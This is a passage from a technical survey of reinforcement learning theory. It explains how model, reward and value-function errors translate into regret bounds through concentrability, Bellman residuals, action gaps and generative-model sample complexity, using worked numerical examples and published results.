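Estimating ε_r and ε_W requires held-out data, which are real transitions that the agent did not train on. For each transition, the agent can compare the observed reward with r̂(s, a) and the observed next state with the model's prediction. In a deterministic process, the distance between the observed and predicted states is the Wasserstein error for that state and action.

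In a random process, the average distance between real and predicted next states can exceed the Wasserstein error. For example, if the next position has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model is perfect, a real next position and one drawn from the model differ by 0.11 on average, although the Wasserstein error is zero. Dann and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second neural network, called a critic, to score real next states higher than predicted ones. If the critic's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the average gap between its scores cannot exceed the Wasserstein error, and by duality the best such critic attains it. An imperfect critic therefore gives too low an estimate, and their bounds include an extra term for this.

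The bound also depends on L̂. If 3 is only the steepest slope found in a sample, and the network's layers give a safe upper limit of 24, using 24 raises the bound in the worked case from 3.94 to 11.9.

We can avoid both L̂ and ε_W by comparing q̂(s, a) with the observed value of r + γV̂(s'). Averaged over many visits to the same state and action, the difference between them is

(r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂,

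which is the only combination of model errors that the proof uses. Its largest size can replace e. For the machine, the difference is −0.063 for keeping a good machine and −0.1 for keeping a worn one, so e falls from 0.163 to 0.1. With η̂ = 0.228, the bound falls from 7.8 to 6.6.

Estimating the true residual requires averaging r + γV̂(s') − V̂(s) over next states before squaring. Averaging the squares from single transitions, without a model, also includes the variance of γV̂(s'), which has nothing to do with the accuracy of V̂. When the owner keeps a good machine, the two possible differences are 0.48 and −0.15. Their root mean square is 0.356, while the true residual is 0.165. The same calculation gives 0.466 for the optimal value function V*, even though its true residual is zero. This is higher than the result for the owner's inaccurate V̂ because V* differs more between the two states.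 Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, give this bias as a reason why researchers have not studied direct minimisation of the residual more extensively.

### Why a held-out average does not certify a worst case

Held-out data usually give an average error, but the maximum error can be much larger. An average reward error of 0.02 is compatible with ε_r = 1, which would make the bound in the worked case 43.

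Reporting the largest held-out error helps only a little. If 1,000 independent records all have errors below 0.02, we can be 95% confident that larger errors make up at most 0.3% of the distribution that produced the data. This doesn't bound the size of those errors, and the agent's policy may take it to the states where they occur.

If the error varies smoothly, the tested states can also bound the error at untested ones. For example, if the error changes by at most 2 per metre and every state is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, the largest error is at most 0.1 above the largest tested error. But if each coordinate needs 10 test values, a state with ten coordinates needs 10 billion test points. So in practice, the worst-case regret bound of 3.94 rests on the assumption that its inputs are right everywhere.

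### Averaging over the states that the policy visits

By the performance difference identity, the expected regret over a distribution of starting states is 1/(1 − γ) times the average one-step loss. Since that loss is at most the sum of the errors in q̂ for the optimal action a* and the chosen action â,

expected regret ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × the average of |Q* − q̂|(s, a*) + |Q* − q̂|(s, â), with s drawn from d^π̂.

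The owner of a worn machine keeps it forever, so the two errors are 0.130 and 0.271 at every step, and the bound is 10 × (0.130 + 0.271) = 4.01.

This average is over the states that π̂ visits, while a held-out average is over the states in the data. The concentrability coefficient C connects them. It is the largest ratio between how often a relevant state-action pair occurs under the policy and how often it occurs in the data. An error that contributes some amount to the data average can contribute at most C times as much to the policy's average, so

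average error under the policy ≤ C × average error in the data.

Suppose the owner learned from the records of a company that replaced its machines early, so only 1% of the records show a worn machine. Suppose also that the owner's action values are exact for a good machine and wrong, as before, for a worn one. The sum of the two errors, averaged over the states in the records, is then 0.01 × 0.401 ≈ 0.004. If the average were also 0.004 under the owner's policy, the regret would be at most 0.04.

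But the owner keeps the machine when it wears out. Starting with a good machine, this policy spends 82% of its discounted time with a worn one, so the ratio for the worn state is 82. The average error under the policy is 0.328, the bound is 3.28, and the regret is 1.89. If the company kept the machine in only a tenth of the records of worn machines, the ratio for that state-action pair is about 820.

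Collecting new data by running π̂ would bring the ratio down to 1 for the actions π̂ takes. But the bound also includes the error for the optimal action in each state, and C is infinite if π̂ never takes that action.

### Greedy choice seeks out overestimates

Even when the data cover every action equally, the average error over the data understates the error for the action that the agent picks. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the agent's estimates of their values have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be one with a positive error, so the estimate is too high by 0.15 on average. With 100 actions, the average overestimate is 0.25.

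Planning repeats this selection at every step. Dann and colleagues describe a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which the agent can learn to visit repeatedly. The policy then performs very well in the model but fails in the real environment, a failure they call simulator exploitation.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a learned reward can also have low training error and still lead to high regret. For example, consider a process with one state and γ = 0.95, where the agent chooses at every step between action a, with reward 0.9, and action b, with reward 0. The learned reward is exact for a but assigns 1 to b. If b makes up 1% of the training data, the average training error is 0.01. The agent always chooses b, so its regret is 18, the entire optimal return.

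If b makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error falls to 0.001, but the regret is still 18. So no positive average error is small enough to guarantee low regret for every data distribution.

A low enough average error guarantees low regret when the data distribution is fixed and covers every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share p of the data, an average reward error of ε̄ means no single error exceeds ε̄/p. With exact transitions and exact planning, regret is then at most 2ε̄/[p(1 − γ)]. For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.4 when the average error is 0.0001, but 40 when it is 0.01, which is twice the largest possible loss. The required accuracy depends on the share of the rarest pair, which is tiny in a large problem.

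Dann and colleagues see the same weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then optimise a policy against it. The usual example of reward hacking is a policy that exploits errors in such a reward model.

### Regret bounds from average residuals

Munos started from a practical mismatch. The classical bounds use the largest error, but most learning algorithms, such as least squares, minimise an average. An L_p norm is a kind of average error: for p = 1 it is the mean absolute error and for p = 2 the root mean square, here weighted by the data distribution. With an exact model, Munos proves that

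expected regret ≤ 2C^(1/p)/(1 − γ) × the L_p norm of the Bellman residual.

The proof compares value functions in the same way as the proof of the worst-case bound, so the average has to cover the paths of both π̂ and an optimal policy. Munos points out that an agent can sample its own path by running π̂ but cannot sample the optimal one, and suggests using a roughly uniform distribution or a random policy instead.

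The size of the bound depends on how C is defined. Munos's simplest version is the largest ratio of a one-step transition probability to the next state's share of the data. If the data are uniform over N states and at least one transition is deterministic, this C equals N. A more refined version is a discounted average of the largest ratios after each number of steps, where the policy can change at every step.

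Munos compares the simple and refined coefficients on a chain of N states. The agent tries to move left or right and succeeds with probability 0.9. The two end states give a reward of 1 per step, and the agent cannot leave them. The simple coefficient is N, because an end state leads to itself with certainty. The refined coefficient is at most 9.1 at γ = 0.9, however long the chain is, because the agent takes time to drift to one end.

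On the same chain, Munos considers approximate value iteration, which fits a simple function to each backup and makes a new error each time. A straight line fitted to minimise the largest error is off by 0.5 somewhere. One fitted to minimise the average error is off by 2/N on average, since it is wrong only at the two ends. For N = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case bound on the regret is 90, nine times the largest possible value. The average-case bound is about 6.5, and the actual regret can be zero.

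Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári show in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the bound can use the root mean square of the ratio instead of its largest value. The average error under a policy equals the average, over the data, of the ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the root mean squares of the ratio and the error. If a policy ends up in a single state out of 1,000 and the data are uniform over all of them, the ratio's largest value approaches 1,000, while its root mean square approaches about 32.

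The gain is smaller when the errors are in the rare states. In the example with the company's records, the root mean square of the ratio is 8.2 instead of 82, but that of the error is 0.040 instead of 0.004, so their product is still 0.328. Farahmand and colleagues also find that the effect of errors in early iterations fades exponentially, so an algorithm with limited samples should use more of them in later iterations.

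A coefficient that covers every possible policy may be infinite. Scherrer's *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* gives an example in which the agent can move from its starting state to any of infinitely many others. No data distribution can give all of these states a share above a fixed minimum, so the ratio of a policy's visits to the data's share has no upper limit. A coefficient that covers only the optimal policy's visits can still be as low as 1 if the data match those visits.

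Some algorithms need only this smaller coefficient. One is Kakade and Langford's Conservative Policy Iteration, which changes its policy in small steps and runs the current policy to evaluate it. Scherrer shows that this caution can slow the algorithm down. The guarantee for reaching an error of order ε allows the number of iterations to grow as 1/ε², while a less cautious method needs only about log(1/ε). Scherrer also describes an algorithm that combines the better coefficient with the faster rate by building a policy that changes over time.

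Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* shows how much regret can depend on how the fit weights the states. The agents divide the states into groups and learn one value per group. If the fit weights all states equally, the regret can be as large as 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the smallest value error achievable with one value per group. If the fit weights each state by how often the resulting policy visits it in the long run, the average regret under those same weights is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times that error. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 39,600 and 198.

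The weights and the policy depend on each other. An agent that learns from its own experience produces these weights automatically, because it sees each state as often as its policy visits it. Van Roy adds random exploration so that a solution always exists, but leaves open whether the learning algorithm converges to that solution.

### Low residuals and good policies

One can also train an agent to minimise its average residual. Geist and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated processes, each with 30 states and four actions, at γ = 0.99. One algorithm searched for the policy whose value function had the lowest average residual, and the other for the policy with the highest average value. Both used exact gradients, so sampling error did not affect the results.

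A Bellman optimality backup never lowers the value function of a policy π at any state, so the residuals are never negative. They can therefore be averaged without squares or absolute values, which avoids the bias from random transitions. The regret of π is at most C/(1 − γ) times this average, where C only has to account for the optimal policy's visits.

The experiment varied C from 1 to 25 by changing the states over which each algorithm averaged. When C was 1, minimising the residual worked as well as maximising value. As C rose, minimising the residual worked much less well, until it barely improved on the initial policy, while maximising value worked equally well throughout. The residual method consistently reached lower residuals, even when its policies were worse. Geist and colleagues conclude that the residual is generally a bad proxy for policy quality.

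With logged data, the residual can be zero even when the value function is very wrong. Suppose the data contain a transition from x to y with reward 1 but no transition out of y. At γ = 0.9, the values V̂(y) = 100 and V̂(x) = 91 satisfy the Bellman equation on every record. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) similarly reports that, in experiments on estimating the value of a fixed policy, value functions trained directly on the Bellman error had lower Bellman errors but higher value errors.

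Practitioners have nevertheless wanted to use Bellman errors to choose among policies when they have only logged data. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that poor results had led many researchers to abandon the idea, but that it can work well under conditions the paper identifies. These findings are consistent with the worst-case bound, which requires a small residual in every state, including y.

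### Training a model against the policies that exploit it

If the agent can still collect data, it can look for the states where its model is least accurate. Dann and colleagues treat this as a game. One player chooses a policy to maximize the gap between the policy's true value and its value in the model, and the other adjusts the model to shrink that gap.

Their bound for a given model has the average-case form. Suppose every policy's value function in the model has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Then no policy's value is wrong by more than

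γLC/(1 − γ) × the average Wasserstein error in the data,

where C is the largest concentrability coefficient over all policies in question. (Their constant κ is C/(1 − γ), because they count visits without normalising them.) With γ = 0.95, L = 3 and an average error of 0.01, the limit is 0.57 if C = 1 and 28.5 if C = 50. The regret of the model's optimal policy is at most twice the limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is therefore useful in the first case and worthless in the second.

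To reduce C, the agent needs data from the policies that would exploit the model. Dann and colleagues find these policies with ordinary reinforcement learning. They keep the real environment but replace the reward for each state and action with the model's one-step Wasserstein error at that pair. A policy that earns a high return in this modified problem passes through many states where the model is wrong. By the same expansion as in the simulation lemma, the value gap for any policy is at most γL times the best return in the modified problem. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the errors with the critic, collects data where they are large, and retrains the model.

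The first experiment compared prediction errors on five simulated control tasks. The initial data under-represented the hardest regions, such as contact with the ground. Compared with a model fitted to those data alone, the new method reduced the error in the hard regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the hard regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the wrong model. However, the comparison is biased towards the new method because only that method received additional data.

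A second experiment was fairer because each method collected a million steps of its own data. The baseline collected its data with a reward-seeking policy and fitted its model by maximum likelihood. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished model and ran them in the real task. Policies trained in the new method's models came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's models failed on three.

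The method requires trying the suspicious actions in the real environment. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot do this, and where data are missing, the critic has nothing to compare the model's predictions with.

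## When actual regret is far below the bound

Two effects can make regret far smaller than a bound allows, even when every input to the bound is correct, but both depend on conditions that may not hold. In many states, the best action is so much better than the others that moderate errors do not change the agent's choice. When an agent estimates its model from random samples, many of the errors cancel in the expected value of the next state.

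### Decisions that errors cannot change

The action gap g(s) is the difference in Q* between the best action in state s and the best non-optimal one. If every action is optimal, no choice loses value, and we set g(s) = 0. Suppose q̂ is within ε of Q*. The greedy action then loses at most 2ε, while any non-optimal action loses at least g(s). The greedy action must therefore be optimal if g(s) exceeds 2ε.

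Only states with gaps between 0 and 2ε can add to the regret. By the performance difference identity,

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) × the share of discounted steps that π̂ spends in states with 0 < g ≤ 2ε.

For the machine, 2ε is 0.54. The gap in the good state is 1.034, which is larger, so the owner is certain to keep a good machine. The gap in the worn state is only 0.231, so the owner may choose the wrong action there. Starting with a good machine, the owner spends 82% of the discounted steps with a worn one, and only those steps can add regret, so the bound falls from 5.41 to 4.43. If ε were below 0.115, the regret would be zero, although the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) could still be as high as 2.3.

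The agent does not know the gaps in Q*, but it can calculate the gaps in q̂. Let ĝ(s) be the difference between the highest and second-highest q̂ in state s. The earlier split of the one-step loss shows that a wrong choice loses at most 2ε − ĝ(s), so regret is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average of max{0, 2ε − ĝ(s)} over the states that π̂ visits. For a worn machine, ĝ is 0.170, which gives a bound of 3.71, compared with an actual regret of 2.31.

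An owner who knows the rewards and uses a sampled model to plan can tolerate even larger errors. Replacing a worn machine is still the best choice even in a model where a good machine always wears out after one step. This is why every model that Rawat fitted produced the optimal policy, however small or unlucky the sample.

### The margin condition

Larger problems usually contain some states with very small gaps, so what matters is how often the agent visits them. The margin condition requires that, for every t > 0, the share of visited states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^α. Setting t = 2ε in the last bound gives

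expected regret ≤ c(2ε)^(1+α)/(1 − γ).

With α = 0 and c = 1, the condition is always true and we recover the ordinary bound. With α = 1, halving the error divides the bound by four. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that c = 0.5 and α = 1. The last column is for a process whose smallest gap is 0.1.

| Action-value error ε | Ordinary bound | Gaps spread evenly from 0 to 2 | No gap below 0.1 |
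|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0 |

The share has to be measured under the learned policy, because mistakes can lead the agent back to the difficult states, as they do for an owner who never replaces a worn machine.

*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) proves the ε^(1+α) bound for processes with two actions. The theorem measures the gaps under the optimal policy's long-run distribution and uses a concentrability coefficient to cover the states that other policies visit. It also covers average errors, with a smaller benefit. If ε is a root-mean-square error and α = 1, the exponent is 4/3 instead of 2. If ε is a mean absolute error, the exponent is 1 for any α, because a small average can consist of a few errors just large enough to reverse decisions.

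Farahmand's example is a random walk on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, solved by repeated Bellman backups. After k backups, the action-value error is proportional to γ^k, while the regret is roughly proportional to γ^(1.85k). When the error falls tenfold, the regret therefore falls about 70-fold.

### Faster learning from logged data

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to any finite number of actions and to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They require the margin condition to hold for every policy the learner might produce. They also require that, at each state-action pair, the probability of an error falls off as quickly as the tail of a normal distribution once the error is well above some typical size *a*.

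The proof groups decisions by how much they lose. A loss between 2^i × a and 2^(i+1) × a can occur only in a state whose gap is no larger than the loss, and the margin condition limits how often the agent visits such states. Such a loss also requires an estimate to be wrong by at least half the loss, which becomes extremely unlikely as i grows. Adding up the groups gives expected regret of order a^(1+α)/(1 − γ). With n records, a is typically of order 1/√n, so expected regret falls as 1/n when α = 1.

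This exponent is natural when states are continuous and Q* is linear in some features of the state. The gap is then zero on the boundary between regions with different best actions and grows in proportion to the distance from it. If no policy concentrates its visits near the boundary, the share of visited states with gaps below t is roughly proportional to t. With finitely many states there is a smallest nonzero gap, and expected regret falls exponentially once the typical error is below half of it. (The printed lemma mistakenly uses the largest reciprocal of a gap here.)

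Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on a process with states in a unit square and two actions, using datasets of 64 to 512 records and 70 runs for each size. On a log-log plot of regret against dataset size, the slope was −0.96, close to the −1 the theory predicts and much steeper than the −0.5 of the usual analysis.

These rates describe one fixed process as the data grow. They do not guarantee low regret at a given sample size, because the gap may be about as small as the sampling error. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and its estimate of the difference in their values has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the gap is 0.3, the agent almost never chooses wrongly and loses 0.0004 on average. If the gap is 0.01, it chooses wrongly 46% of the time but loses only 0.005 on average. The average loss is largest, at 0.017, when the gap is about 0.075. This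 maximum is proportional to the standard deviation, so it shrinks only as 1/√n as the sample size n grows.

### Continuous actions

A robot that can apply any force between −1 and 1 usually has no action gap, because forces very close to the best one are almost as good. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, replace the gap with the rate at which the loss grows around the best action. They assume that an action at distance d from the best one loses at least κd^p, and that the error q̂ − Q* changes by at most Λd^q between two actions a distance d apart.

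If the greedy action is a distance d from the best one, its loss is at least κd^p. It is also at most Λd^q, since the change in the error between the two actions has to make up for the loss. Combining the two limits gives, for p > q,

one-step loss ≤ Λ^(p/(p−q)) × κ^(−q/(p−q)).

For p = 2 and q = 1, this limit is Λ²/κ. For example, let Q* be −a² and the estimate −a² + 0.1a. The greedy action is 0.05 and loses 0.0025, while the limit is 0.01. An irregular error of the same size can cause a larger loss. If the estimate is too low by 0.1 at a = 0 and too high by 0.1 at a = 0.447, the agent may choose the second action and lose 0.2. This loss equals the full 2ε, so the 2ε bound does not improve when the error is small but not smooth.

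When Λ shrinks as 1/√n and κ has a positive minimum over states, regret falls at least as fast as n^(−p/(2(p−q))), which is 1/n for p = 2 and q = 1. If κ can be arbitrarily small, the rate also depends on how often the agent visits such states. When the share of states with κ ≤ t is at most a constant times t^(1/m), regret falls at least as fast as n^(−r), where r is the smaller of p/(2(p−q)) and (m+1)/(2m). This gives n^(−0.75) for p = 2, q = 1 and m = 2. Wang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these exponents under their assumptions, which include a finite concentrability coefficient.

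The error is smooth enough in an inventory problem where a shop knows how orders and demand change its stock but must learn the distribution of demand. If demand has a sufficiently regular density, a slightly larger order shifts the distribution of tomorrow's stock only slightly. If customers buy only in whole units, a slightly larger order can move all the probability to different stock levels, and the smoothness condition may fail.

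### Errors that cancel when the agent averages

The simulation lemma allows for the most harmful arrangement of model errors, which random sampling rarely produces. Researchers study errors from random sampling using a generative model, a simulator that returns an independent next state for any state and action. The agent draws N next states for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as P̂, and plans in the resulting model. Here the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and ε now denotes the regret that the agent will accept.

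Jamieson, in the lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, derives the sample size that the simulation lemma implies. With |S| states, the absolute errors in a next-state distribution add up to about √(|S|/N), so the lemma allows an error of about √(|S|/N)/(1 − γ)² in a policy's value. Setting this error equal to ε gives, up to constants and logarithms,

N of order |S|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

That many samples make the model accurate for every policy at once, which is more than the agent needs. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability and the agent draws 1,000 samples. About 37% of the states never appear in the sample, and δ is about 0.37. At γ = 0.99, the total variation bound allows an error of 37 in the expected value of the next state. But P̂V* is the average of V* over 1,000 independent draws, so its standard error is at most 1.6. The errors from states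 that appear too often and too rarely tend to cancel.

Averaging removes |S| from the required sample size N, so an agent can estimate Q* to within ε with N of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). But Jamieson points out that applying the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound to the resulting greedy policy raises the requirement to 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²).

### Why the next value cannot be very uncertain at every step

The fourth power of the horizon comes from assuming that the next state's value could be anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) at every step. The table is for a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good, with γ = 0.99.

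| Chance of breakdown per step | Value while running | Standard deviation of the next value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 2.9 |

A quantity between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of 50, but here the standard deviation never exceeds about 5. Frequent breakdowns keep the value low, so each one reduces it only slightly, while rare breakdowns add little variance.

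The general argument uses an identity for the variance of the discounted return. This variance is the sum of the variances that the individual transitions contribute, with the contribution of the t-th transition weighted by γ^(2t). The return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)². Spread over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, this leaves an average variance of order 1/(1 − γ) per step. The typical standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 10 at γ = 0.99 instead of 100. Dividing by √N and adding over the horizon gives a total error of order 1/((1 − γ)^1.5 × √N), and therefore

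N of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

The breakdown example shows the same cubic growth. To estimate the machine's value with a standard error of 1, the agent needs about 56 samples when γ = 0.9 and the breakdown chance is 10%, and about 62,000 when γ = 0.99 and the chance is 1%. The second case has a horizon ten times longer and needs about 1,100 times as many samples.

For γ = 0.99, 1,000 states and a target regret of 1, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

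| Argument | Order of N | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma | \|S\|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹¹ |
| Accurate Q*, then the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound | 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 10¹² |
| Variance argument | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ |

### Which targets the theorems cover

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that the cubic order is sufficient and necessary for estimating Q*. Bounding the resulting policy's regret is harder because it involves V̂, which the agent computes from the same samples as P̂. V̂ therefore depends on the errors in P̂, so those errors need not average out. In a 2013 journal article, the same researchers obtained the cubic order for regret as well, but only for regret targets up to 1/√((1 − γ)|S|). With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.32, while regret can be as large as 100.

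In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) raise the limit to 1/√(1 − γ) for γ of at least one half, or 10 in the same example. For each state s, they construct an altered model in which s has a fixed value. The altered model's value function does not depend on the samples drawn at s, so the errors in those samples average out as before. If the fixed value equals V̂(s), the altered and original models have the same value function. Since V̂(s) is not known in advance, the proof covers a grid of possible values. The result holds for any planning method, but if the method's policy falls short of the model's optimum by ζ, the regret bound grows by 9ζ/(1 − γ).

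Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, cover every target up to 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible regret. They replace the grid with two endpoints on either side of V̂(s), which also removes the horizon from the logarithm. With probability at least 1 − p, the regret is at most ε when N is at least

37² × ln(16|S||A|/p)/((1 − γ)³ε²),

where |A| is the number of actions. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and p = 0.05, this is about 20 billion samples per pair. Jamieson's derivation from the simulation lemma gives about 565 billion with its constants included, so the guaranteed saving here is a factor of 28, far less than the 100,000 in the table. The advantage grows with the number of states and the horizon.

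The cubic order is minimax, so no method can guarantee the target on every process with substantially fewer samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the lower bound from the 2013 article also applies to learning a policy and to targets up to order 1/(1 − γ). Zurek and Chen report gaps in the proof of that bound and prove their own lower bound for agents that fix their sample sizes in advance. The disagreement does not affect the cubic dependence on the horizon. Zurek and Chen credit a 2020 paper by Feng and co-workers with establishing that dependence, even for agents that choose each sample based on earlier ones.

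### When the errors do not cancel or the gaps are too small

All these sample sizes assume independent draws from the true process. If the simulator is wrong, more samples bring the agent's estimate closer to a wrong value. Suppose the simulator uses 0.5% for the machine with a 1% chance of breaking down. The agent's estimate of the machine's value converges to 66.9, while the true value is 50.3. After a million samples the sampling error is only about 0.3, but the bias is still 16.6. If the agent could instead choose a safe option worth 66, it would turn it down and lose 15.7. Comparing the simulator with real breakdowns would reveal the problem. A learner whose function class cannot represent Q* has a similar bias, which Hu and colleagues rule out by assumption.

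Action gaps also depend on how often the agent acts. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward per second when it steers badly, and the effective horizon is 10 seconds. With 10 decisions per second, each bad decision loses about 0.1, so an action-value error of 0.02 cannot change the choice. With 100 decisions per second, the gap is 0.01 and the same error can reverse every decision. The robot then always steers badly, and its regret is about 10. A margin condition measured at one decision rate therefore does not carry over to a faster one. For α = 1, deciding ten times as often multiplies both c and the horizon factor by ten, so the bound can become 100 times larger.

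A gap prevents a wrong choice only if it is large compared with the errors for all the actions in that state, including those with little data. Suppose the best action has value 0 and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. It has tried each of 100 inferior actions, all worth −0.5, four times. Every trial has normal noise with standard deviation 1. The average absolute error over the records is about 0.02, far below half the gap. But the estimates for the inferior actions have standard deviation 0.5, so at least one of them almost certainly looks better than the best action, and the agent loses 0.5 by choosing it. An agent with a generative model could avoid this by sampling every action equally often, but one with logged data has to use error limits that reflect how often each action appears.
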